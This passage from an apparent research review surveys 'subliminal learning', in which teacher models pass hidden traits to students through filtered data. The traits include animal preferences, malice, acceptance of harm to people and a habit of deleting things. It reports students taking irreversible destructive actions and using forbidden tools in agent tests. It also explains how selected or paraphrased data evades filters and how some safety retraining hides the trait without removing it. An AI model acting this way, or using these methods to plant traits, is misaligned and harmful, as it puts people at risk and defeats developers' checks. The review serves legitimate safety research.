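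Choosing a teacher from another model family would reduce the risk, but in the experiments on refusals, training on another model's answers preserved a model's other skills less well than training on its own. So the developers with the most reason to use self-written data also meet the shared-start condition.

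## What carries the hidden signal and how fragile it is

The theorem explains why a student that shares its teacher's starting weights should move towards the teacher. It doesn't identify what in a list of numbers carries a preference for owls, or predict how strong the effect will be. The explanations researchers have proposed since 2025 partly overlap, because some locate the signal in the text and others describe what changes inside the student.

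### Entangled tokens

In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, meaning that a model can't make one more likely without also raising the other. Nief, Fu and colleagues, who summarise the idea in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the example of "owl" and "087". The cause would lie in the model's last layer, which computes a score *z* for each token *k* from the final activations **h** and a vector **u** belonging to that token. If the activations shift by a small amount ε towards "owl", every other score changes too:

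$$z_k = \mathbf{u}_k \cdot \mathbf{h}, \qquad \Delta z_k = \varepsilon\,\mathbf{u}_k \cdot \mathbf{u}_{\text{owl}}$$

The activations typically have a few thousand dimensions and the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so the token vectors can't all be independent. If the vector for "087" points partly in the same direction as the one for "owl", a teacher with a preference for owls will output "087" slightly more often. A student that learns to output "087" more often will also output "owl" slightly more often. This would also explain why the effect rarely crosses between models, since each model has its own token vectors.

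Two findings suggest that entanglement is at most part of the explanation. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues excluded entangled tokens from the training data, and the student still acquired the preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues report that a student with a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had simply made the word "cat" more likely, it should turn up when the student is asked for its least favourite animal as well as its favourite.

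### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions in a text where two teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. With *q*a and *q*b for the two teachers' probabilities, position *t* is a divergence token if

$$\arg\max_k q_a(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \neq \arg\max_k q_b(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose one teacher loves owls and another loves cats, and both continue the same list one digit at a time. The probabilities here are invented.

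| Text so far | Owl teacher's top choices | Cat teacher's top choices | Divergence token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412, 533, 6 | 5 (40%), 7 (35%) | 7 (40%), 5 (35%) | Yes |
| 412, 533, 65 | 4 (60%) | 4 (55%) | No |
| 412, 533, 654 | comma (98%) | comma (98%) | No |

If the owl teacher writes 654 where a teacher with a different preference would write 674, only the middle digit is a divergence token. A person checking the data would find 654 no more suspicious than 674.

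Divergence tokens make up a small share of the text, but Nief and colleagues report that the transfer disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training loss. This is good evidence that the student needs them to acquire the trait. It does not show how a choice between 5 and 7 changes the student's answer to a question about animals, which Blank and colleagues set out to explain.

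### A steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that software adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, like the refusal direction in SafeSteer. Blank and colleagues propose that a system message about loving cats acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns the same vector from the teacher's numbers. They measured the two vectors as average changes in the activations **h** on number prompts *x*:

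$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{h}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - \mathbf{h}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{h}_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - \mathbf{h}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here *s* is the system message, and **h** without a label belongs to the original model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the student's vector became steadily more aligned with the teacher's during training. Students trained on neutral numbers showed little such alignment (cosine similarity of about 0.1).

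The researchers then intervened on both the teacher and the student. The teacher's numbers no longer passed on the trait when the researchers removed the vector from its activations but kept the system message, and they did pass it on when the researchers added the vector without the system message. Cancelling the student's own vector after training removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

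According to this account, the vector makes a model talk about cats and also shifts its choice of digits in ways specific to that model. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the digits. A student can predict those digits better by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Adding the vector to the untrained model at a single position lowered its average per-token loss on the cat teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the improvement from the cat message itself.

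The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the better an animal's vector worked when added directly to the model, the more students tended to learn to prefer that animal (a correlation of 0.75). Neither adding the vector nor training students on the data produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. The peacock's vector worked well, but students learned to prefer peacocks only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

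The vector also seems specific to one set of trained weights. Numbers from a Qwen2.5 7B teacher raised the preference for cats in a Qwen2.5 7B student from 2.0% to 67.7%. In Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 14 billion parameters, the preference changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points.

The steering vector explained only part of the cat preference in Qwen, and it does not explain the transfer in the small network that recognises handwritten digits. Blank and colleagues trained only the terms that add a constant to each of that network's layers. Those terms are enough to learn a fixed vector, but the student did no better than guessing.

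In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) steered teachers with a trained vector instead of a system message. They recovered the vector from the teachers' data, but their preliminary attempts with prompted teachers failed, perhaps because a system message is only roughly equivalent to a single vector.

### Log-linearity

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from a regularity in the probabilities of language models. The log-probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* under a system message *s* is approximately the product of two vectors, one for the prompt and answer and one for the system message:

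$$\log p(y \mid x, s) \approx \psi(x,y) \cdot \phi(s)$$

The score of a training example is the amount by which the system message raises the answer's log-probability:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x, s) - \log p(y \mid x) \approx \psi(x,y)\cdot\big(\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)\big)$$

An example with a positive score pushes a student slightly towards the behaviour in the system message, even if the text has nothing to do with that behaviour. If the scores average 0.01 and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the score of one example is almost all noise. But over 10,000 independent examples, the scores add up to about 100, with a standard deviation of 30.

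Data from a biased teacher have this tilt automatically. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* that the average score of a prompted teacher's answers equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its answers with and without the trait message, so the average is never negative.

Log-linearity also implies that the data don't have to be written by a biased teacher. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing set of preference pairs, scored each pair by the chosen answer's Δ minus the rejected answer's, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. In one case, the system message told a model to respond in Spanish. A student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish, even though the original data contained no Spanish. The effects also passed between model families, unlike most effects carried by number sequences.

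Hu, Koyejo and Potts replicated this in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. A one-billion-parameter model selected 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs to promote either flattery or malice. Students trained with DPO on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than students trained on random pairs, even when they were unrelated to the model that made the selection.

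Liu and colleagues tested the idea on number sequences. A single example's score barely predicted how far one training step on it would move the student towards the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group, the groups' average scores correlated much more strongly with the students' movement after 200 steps, at 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging out noise explains part of this increase, but the result is consistent with an effect that builds up over many examples.

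However, the score did not explain transfer between models. Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers each wrote 40,000 sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 of its teacher's sequences that it scored highest. A Gemma student named the owl in 29.3% of its answers after learning from a Gemma teacher, but in 2.1% and 1.5% after learning from the Qwen and Llama teachers. In five of the six mixed pairings, the selected owl data had a higher average initial score than the data in the matching same-model pairing, so a high initial score is not enough for transfer. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that preference data may transfer between models more easily because they cover more diverse directions than ordinary SFT data.

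### The case for a LoRA artefact

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. This addition is built from two matrices whose width is called the rank. A higher rank lets training change the model in more ways. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their open-weight models.

Nief and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B teachers a favourite animal and had each write 10,000 valid number sequences, usually with six random seeds. They trained Qwen students at ranks from 1 to 512 and by full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each. The table gives the percentage of Qwen's answers that named the teacher's favourite.

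| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

Transfer of animal preferences peaked at an intermediate rank that varied by animal, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. The preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Preferences also transferred to Gemma, but Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no transfer for cats, eagles or wolves. The sweep across ranks makes subliminal learning look both more common and more fragile, since testing only rank 8 would have missed much of the effect for wolves and eagles.

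The system message mattered as much as the rank. Qwen's default message is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Nief and colleagues trained and tested students with this message, with a version that named ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, and with none. These are the results for wolves at rank 32, again in per cent:

| Message in training | Tested with Qwen message | Tested with no message | Tested with ChatGPT message |
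|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The student trained with the Qwen message scored 12.9% when tested without a message, which may be Qwen's normal rate in that setting. Without a message, the student scored between 10.7% and 13.1% at every rank from 2 to 256. The untrained model's score of 8.9% was measured with the Qwen message, so comparing the two scores doesn't show that the student kept some of its preference.

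To locate the effect, the researchers switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. When it was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system message, the student kept most of its preference for cats or eagles. When it was active everywhere except at that word, the preference almost disappeared. In students trained without a system message, the chat template's markers had the same role. Training seems to attach the preference to tokens that occur in every example, so the student shows it again when those tokens are present.

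Using the same message in training and testing does not always help, though. With the ChatGPT message in both, the preference for cats never exceeded 1.3%. The preference for owls reached 57.9% when the researchers moved the Qwen message to the start of the user's prompt for testing, compared with at most 21.4% when it stayed in place. A nonsense message about ceiling fans and umbrellas barely changed the preference for wolves but raised the preference for eagles to 46.2%.

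### Evidence for and against the claim

Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning did not pass on animal preferences in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 3 7B. But it could pass on other traits with stronger teachers. For example, the researchers used steering vectors to make teachers talk like a pirate or like Shakespeare, and had them write number sequences. Students acquired these styles from the numbers even with full fine-tuning, though less often than with LoRA.

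Hu and colleagues reasoned that a student can imitate a hidden system message more easily if training can change how it processes the tokens of its own system message. They produced subliminal learning without LoRA by training only the embedding matrix, the table that converts each token into numbers at the start of the network. This strengthened the transfer of animal preferences and produced it in two Llama 3 models that had shown little of it with the usual LoRA method. When they did use LoRA, adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the system message in both training and testing also strengthened the effect. Nief and colleagues' experiments with the word "Qwen" fit the same reasoning.

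Whether Llama students pick up the teacher's trait depends on the set-up. Hu and colleagues reconstructed the teacher's message from data that had barely changed Llama students, so the data contained the trait although ordinary training did not transfer it. In Liu and colleagues' LoRA runs, Llama's preference for owls rose from 1.0% to an average of 17.8%, with a standard deviation of 22.5, while preferences for four other animals stayed below 1%. Blank and colleagues passed a preference for tigers to Llama by having the teacher paraphrase the Alpaca examples.

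The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it includes nothing about LoRA and doesn't give the size of the effect. The digit network learns subliminally when all its weights are trained, so full fine-tuning doesn't rule out the effect, but in a large language model it may make a weak trait too faint to detect. The learning rate could also matter. Nief and colleagues list a single rate, 0.0002, while Blank and colleagues used 0.00001 for full fine-tuning with steered teachers. If Nief and colleagues also used 0.0002 for full fine-tuning, the higher rate may have hidden some of the transfer.

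The original evidence doesn't help much either, because Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains its models. Those results fit the claim if the service uses LoRA, but contradict it if the service changes all the weights.

The two teams also disagree about whether transfer depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues found transfer with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but not with plain gradient descent, even when both reached a similar loss. They attribute the difference to a few LoRA weights with very large gradients, which drown out the small signal from the trait. Nief and colleagues report similar transfer with both methods, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result using Nief and colleagues'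 settings.

Animal preferences may also be a poor guide to broader traits. Scoring them depends on a single word, and Nief and colleagues note that students of wolf teachers often named the wolverine, which did not count. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen students of a malicious teacher gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Students of an owl teacher named the owl 30.7% of the time, but with a standard deviation of 15.7. The broader trait was much more consistent than the owl preference in Qwen, but it did not transfer to Llama.

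Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, found that methods based on subliminal learning worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours. Their two methods rewrite or select ordinary instruction data, so the result doesn't directly contradict Liu and colleagues'. But it makes it hard to say whether broad traits are generally more or less fragile than a preference for owls.

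### Predictions for long answers

The answers in Magpie data are mostly ordinary language and can be hundreds of tokens long. Entanglement predicts that a teacher's favourite word would slightly raise the frequency of other words that share its direction, and that the student would then use the favourite word more often in every context. It predicts little about a disposition such as accepting harm to reach a goal, which doesn't correspond to any one token.

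If divergence tokens carry the signal, a long answer could carry more of it than a short list of numbers, because writing one involves many more choices between equally good words. Leaving those tokens out of the loss should then weaken the transfer, as it did with number sequences. The effect of Magpie's greedy decoding is hard to predict, because Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats transferred best with greedy decoding, while the preference for eagles transferred best at a higher temperature.

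The steering-vector account predicts that a trait can pass through any kind of text the vector affects, provided that adding the vector directly can produce the trait. Blank and colleagues confirmed this for code, using a preference for cats, and for paraphrased instructions, using the tiger preference. They also found that two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one of them trained to reason at length, respond similarly to each other's text. A vector from the ordinary version lowered that model's loss by 61.3% on its own trait-related writing and by 57.3% on the reasoning version's. The reduction across versions was smaller for numbers. Ordinary language may therefore carry a trait between related models better than numbers do, although these texts had not been filtered and could mention the trait openly.

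If log-linearity holds, selecting data can have the same effect as using a biased teacher. If Magpie's length filter or reward model happens to favour answers with a positive score for some trait, the student could acquire the trait even though the teacher doesn't have it. A developer could check for this by training a second student on the same number of randomly selected conversations.

Nief and colleagues' results suggest that a hidden trait would appear mainly when the student is used in its training format. Magpie students normally see the same chat template in training and in use, so the template's markers could trigger the trait in ordinary conversations. A developer who trains a student with one system message and tests it with another might miss a trait that users would encounter.

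## Dispositions passed on through ordinary correct answers

Developers who distil a model normally train it on a teacher's worked answers to real questions, and the teacher often comes from another model family. DeepSeek, for example, trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a teacher's disposition passes to its student under similar conditions. The disposition they studied is how readily a model accepts a risk to people to reach a goal. They use "imprinting" to mean a shift in a student's decisions towards its teacher's disposition, caused by training on ordinary task answers.

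### Two teachers with opposite dispositions

Tang and Yen turned one model, Qwen3-32B, into two teachers. They used another model to write 22 short scenarios that stop at a decision, each with two possible endings. In one scenario, a change carries a two per cent chance of injury. The narrator either delays the change until the risk is gone or treats two per cent "as low enough to proceed".

Both teachers trained on the same scenarios but towards opposite endings. At one layer of the model, the software added a small disturbance δ to the activations, chosen to push the model towards the unwanted ending *y*⁻. Training then adjusted the weights θ so that the model would write the wanted ending *y*⁺ anyway:

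$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \log p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x,\delta), \qquad \min_\theta\; -\log p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x,\delta^{*})$$

A control model went through the same training with trivial content, such as whether to record distances in metres or feet. Tang and Yen had good reason to include it because, in a pilot with a different format, training on statements unrelated to safety had produced 68% of the increase in harmful choices when models answered without reasoning first.

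They measured the disposition with ManagerBench, in which a model running some operation chooses between its goal and a safer option. Harm avoidance is how often the model rejects the harmful action when people are at risk. Control pragmatism is how often it pursues its goal when only property is at risk. A model that always chose the safer option would score 100% on harm avoidance and 0% on control pragmatism.

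The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of the risky scenarios, compared with 24.9% for the harm-accepting teacher and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding teacher. The control stayed close to the original, at 48.6%. Neither teacher changed significantly in general knowledge or in how often it complied with harmful requests, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have seen nothing unusual.

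The teachers then answered science and engineering questions step by step. Tang and Yen started with 16,364 questions and kept one only if the original model, both altered teachers and the control all answered it correctly at least once. The remaining 6,943 questions and their answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. Every student was trained on the same questions, and only the wording of the correct answers depended on the teacher.

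The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B from Mistral and Granite-4.1-8B from IBM. None of them has the same base model as the teacher, although Qwen2.5-7B comes from the same developer. Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which comes from the same developer as Ministral.

### What the students chose

The table gives each student's harm avoidance in per cent.

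| Teacher model | Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.0 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 |
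| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 |

The two altered Qwen3 teachers were 31.4 points apart. Their students were 27.7 points apart for Qwen2.5-7B, 23.5 for Granite and 15.2 for Ministral, so the students reproduced between about half and nine-tenths of the teachers' difference.

The 27.7-point gap in the headline result for Qwen2.5-7B, 31.0% against 58.7%, is on the high side. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with two other random seeds, the gap was 18.7 and 23.2 points. Granite's gap also shrank, to 18.6 and 16.7 points. The difference was in the same direction and highly significant in every run.

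After learning from the harm-accepting teacher, Ministral avoided harm significantly more often than before, while Qwen2.5-7B showed a drop that was not significant. The students would have avoided harm more often if they had learned from the original Qwen3-32B instead. Someone who tested a model only before and after such training could easily overlook the teacher's influence.

The Mistral teachers had less effect, although their own harm avoidance also differed widely (21.2% against 48.0%). The gap between the students was 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral and almost nothing for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. Having the same developer as the teachers evidently wasn't enough for strong transfer, since Ministral's gap was larger with the Qwen teachers.

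Training on answers from each of the three Qwen3 teachers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on unseen science questions from 36.5% to between 54.8% and 57.9%. The student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers also became less willing to go ahead when only property was at stake, and its control pragmatism fell from 93.5% to 85.4%. It had learned to favour caution more, rather than to recognise danger better.

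In one scenario, an AI that manages a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by using faster routes, but they carry a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher called the risk acceptable in the industry and chose the faster routes, while the other student prioritized ethics and public trust and kept the safe routes.

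### Harmful requests and forbidden tools

The disposition did not extend consistently to refusals. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 12.5% of harmful requests before training and 20.5% to 22.0% afterwards, whichever Qwen3 teacher had written the answers. This resembles the loss of safeguards that other researchers have found after harmless fine-tuning. Granite, however, complied slightly less often after training. There was no consistent order among the teachers on SORRY-Bench, another test of harmful requests, either.

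Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, offer a possible reason. They misaligned teachers on one type of request, such as giving advice or summarising, in one subject, such as medicine. They then used these teachers to train students, built on the same model, on harmless prompts. The students misbehaved most on the type of request their teacher had been misaligned on, and the subject mattered less. Tang and Yen's teachers had learned to make decisions under pressure, so the students' decisions might well change more than their replies to harmful requests.

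Tang and Yen also tried PropensityBench, where an agent's permitted tool keeps failing and a forbidden tool would solve the problem. When the forbidden tool had an openly harmful name, Granite taught by the harm-accepting teacher used it in 74.7% of the scenarios where it called any tool, compared with 68.1% for Granite taught by the harm-avoiding teacher. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 30.6% and 25.5%. This evidence is weaker than the ManagerBench results because Qwen2.5-7B called a tool in only 17% of scenarios when taught by the harm-avoiding teacher, against 37% when taught by the harm-accepting one, and the difference for Granite largely disappears if unfinished scenarios count as failures.

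### The LoRA objection

Tang and Yen report only students trained with LoRA at rank 64. Without students trained at other ranks or with full fine-tuning for comparison, their results can't show whether hidden transfer depends on LoRA, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* claims.

Imprinting looks less fragile than the animal preferences behind that claim, which often vanished when the system message in the test differed from the one in training. ManagerBench supplies its own system message, which the students had not seen during training, and the gap still appeared. It also appeared in students with different base models, where number sequences have mostly failed to pass on preferences.

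Other work shows that hidden transfer doesn't always need LoRA. Tang and colleagues, whose Pythia experiments varied the models' starting weights, also passed on an animal preference using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. They tested a different trait in a very small model, so a more direct test would repeat the imprinting experiment with full fine-tuning. Developers who use LoRA have reason for concern whatever the result.

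### Which parts of the answers carry the disposition

About 2% of the tokens in the answers were divergence tokens, where the other teacher would have chosen a different token. Most of the common divergence tokens were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting, and none of the 40 most frequent for either teacher was a term about harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. Searching for suspicious words would therefore miss the signal, which depends on where a word occurs.

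Tang and Yen retrained two students without counting these tokens in the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of other tokens, chosen at random.

| Student | Tokens left out | Harm-avoiding teacher (%) | Harm-accepting teacher (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 51.3 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
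| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5 | 28.1 | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6 | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence | 46.3 | 36.8 | 9.5 |

Leaving out divergence tokens shrank the gap by 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Granite compared with the random control, with no significant loss of accuracy. The Granite result is more convincing because its 9.5-point gap is well below the smallest gap in the three ordinary runs. Qwen2.5-7B's 19.6-point gap is within the range that different random seeds produced without masking. The masked students had only one seed each.

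The difference between the two students also corresponds to a direction in their weights. With *W*₀ for the original weights and Δ*W* for what each student's training added, Tang and Yen built models between the two:

$$W(\alpha) = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{avoid}} + \alpha\,(\Delta W_{\text{accept}} - \Delta W_{\text{avoid}})$$

As α rose from 0 to 1, harmful choices became steadily more common. A random change of the same size had no comparable effect. Moving the same distance towards the original teacher's student produced about a third of the increase in Granite and half in Qwen2.5-7B, so the direction isn't unique to the two altered teachers.

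Students also picked up the teacher's disposition in an on-policy version, where each student answered the questions itself and a teacher only scored the tokens. Averaged over three seeds, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are smaller than those from ordinary training, but the learning rate was ten times lower and Tang and Yen had not tuned the settings, so the sizes are hard to compare. Askin and colleagues, whose students shared the teacher's base model, found that misalignment passed on more strongly through on-policy distillation than through SFT.

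### Rewriting the answers and retraining the students

If the teacher's choice of words carries the disposition, another model might remove it by paraphrasing. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the Qwen3 teachers' answers, then trained all three students on each rewritten set. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm significantly more often. The gap varied widely. With Ministral's rewrites, it was 17.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 3.7 for Ministral itself.

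Rewriting the answers also had its own effect. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the original teacher's answers made it 14.5 points less harm-avoiding than before when Ministral had rewritten them, and 18.6 points more harm-avoiding when Granite had. Ministral was the least cautious of the three models to begin with, so Qwen2.5-7B may have inherited its lower caution from Ministral. Inheritance doesn't explain Granite's effect as easily, because Granite had also been less cautious than Qwen2.5-7B.

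The paraphrases evidently kept much of the original signal. In answers rewritten by Qwen2.5-7B, 63% to 66% of the words taken from divergence positions were again divergence tokens, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words.

Tang and Yen then tried to correct students that had already learned from the harm-accepting teacher, and applied the same methods to students of the original teacher for comparison. General DPO used 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers from a public dataset, and safety SFT used safe answers to the same prompts. Targeted DPO used 5,000 pairs about decisions like those in ManagerBench. The table again shows harm avoidance in per cent.

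| Student | Teacher | No further training | Safety SFT | General DPO | Targeted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6 | 3.1 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 3.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7 | 7.6 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 4.1 | 65.5 | 55.0 |

DPO made every student more cautious without closing the gap. General DPO narrowed the gap from 16.6 points to 7.0 for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, it also lowered control pragmatism from 92.7% to 75.4% in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher.

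Safety SFT made all four students far less harm-avoiding and less accurate, and each complied with at least 60% of the HarmBench requests. Tang and Yen do not explain why.

After general DPO, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with only 4% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the student of the original teacher. A developer relying on HarmBench would therefore have picked the model more willing to put people at risk. The Granite student's use of openly harmful tools in PropensityBench also fell, from 74.7% to 26.4%. When the same tools had harmless names, the rate was still 70.4%, so DPO seems to have taught the student to avoid alarming names more than harmful actions.

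Replacing some of the answers with the original teacher's during distillation worked better for Qwen2.5-7B. With half replaced, its harm avoidance was 47.4%, about the same as with the original teacher alone. Granite needed three-quarters replaced. This remedy requires the developer to know which teacher is causing the problem and to have a better one.

### An agent that learns to delete

Many student models now learn to act as agents from records of a teacher's plans and tool calls. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response, which gave it a habit of deleting things. They then had this teacher write plans for harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test, and filtered out any plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove",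 "clean" or "prune". They trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining plans and tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

Across three training runs, the student's first real action was destructive in an average of 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The rate varied widely between runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. In a later check, removing a single plan from the 8.8% student's training data raised its rate to 27.8%. The experiment shows that the habit can pass on, but gives only a rough estimate of how strongly.

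Part of the increase appeared even when the teacher had not been trained to prefer deletion. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks acted destructively in 16.4% of trials. In a closer control, the teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action, and its student acted destructively in 6.9%. Dang and colleagues attribute these increases to the teachers' terse style. The deletion teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words and about one tool call, compared with 65 words and 3.5 calls for the original model, and the control teachers wrote in the same terse style. A student that learns this style acts immediately, sometimes by deleting something.

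They therefore built a second test, in which the tools really ran and the student could look up information before acting. The two control students chose a destructive action first in about 5% of cases, close to the untrained model's 3.2%, while the deletion teacher's student did so in 24.9%. Of that student's episodes, 33.9% ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the closer control and 6.4% for the untrained model. Style can't explain that difference, since the control students had learned the same style.

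The filter may have created a signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans, but almost none of the controls'. Some tasks disappeared from the data, and the selection of remaining plans could reflect the teacher's habit even if every plan was harmless. In 8 of 10 conditions, the runs that kept less data tended to produce more destructive students, though this could be chance. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the filter kept most of the plans from larger Qwen teachers and their students still became more destructive. Tang and Yen avoided the problem by giving every student the same questions.

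Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the habit. The surviving plans were, if anything, more cautious than the closer control's, so a student that only copied the visible actions should have become safer. The students also nearly always obeyed when a prompt explicitly forbade destruction, but their default behavior without such an instruction had changed.

### Sampled text or full probabilities

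Some properties of a teacher model pass to a student through the teacher's text, while others pass mainly through its probabilities for each token. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two routes using identical texts. They fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma teachers on multiple-choice science questions, then had them write number sequences or answers to 3,000 unrelated general questions. The smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 50.0% before training on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science.

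| Training | Teacher not fine-tuned on ARC (%) | Teacher fine-tuned on ARC's separate training questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled numbers | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| Probabilities on numbers | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| Sampled answers | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| Probabilities on answers | 49.0 | 56.7 |

Sampled text worked as well as probabilities here, even when it consisted only of numbers. Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights, so LoRA can't explain the result. But they ran each experiment once, and the Gemma students barely improved on this test. On the harder GPQA Diamond, students started near the 25% expected from guessing, and training on sampled numbers added an average of 3.2 points, or about six of 198 questions. The teachers had also learned to answer with a single letter in the test's exact format, and the Qwen students may have picked up some of that habit instead of knowledge about science.

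By contrast, behaviour that a teacher showed only in response to a hidden trigger rarely passed to students trained on its sampled text, but passed far more often to students trained on its output probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a broad property alters a teacher's output at many positions, so ordinary samples contain traces of it. On this account, a general attitude to risk should survive in a dataset of finished answers.

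*Beyond Owls* reports a similar split between two skills. Letter counting passed to the student through sampled text, but the ability to predict a random neural network's output passed to a significant degree only through the teacher's probabilities. The student reached 59.8% on letter counting, while the best steering vector raised the untrained model only from 27.3% to 48.8%. A single vector therefore can't explain everything such a student learns.

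### Transfer between model families

The Granite students of Qwen3 teachers are the clearest evidence that a disposition can pass from one model family to another through ordinary answers. Dang and colleagues' evidence is weaker. Their Qwen2.5-7B student of a Llama teacher acted destructively in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% before training, but in one of three runs the rate fell to 3.6%.

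Number sequences pass on much less between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, animal preferences did not pass between OLMo and Qwen. Tang and colleagues found transfer between Pythia and OLMo, but only 14% of runs beat every control, and the median gain in those runs was 2.5 percentage points.

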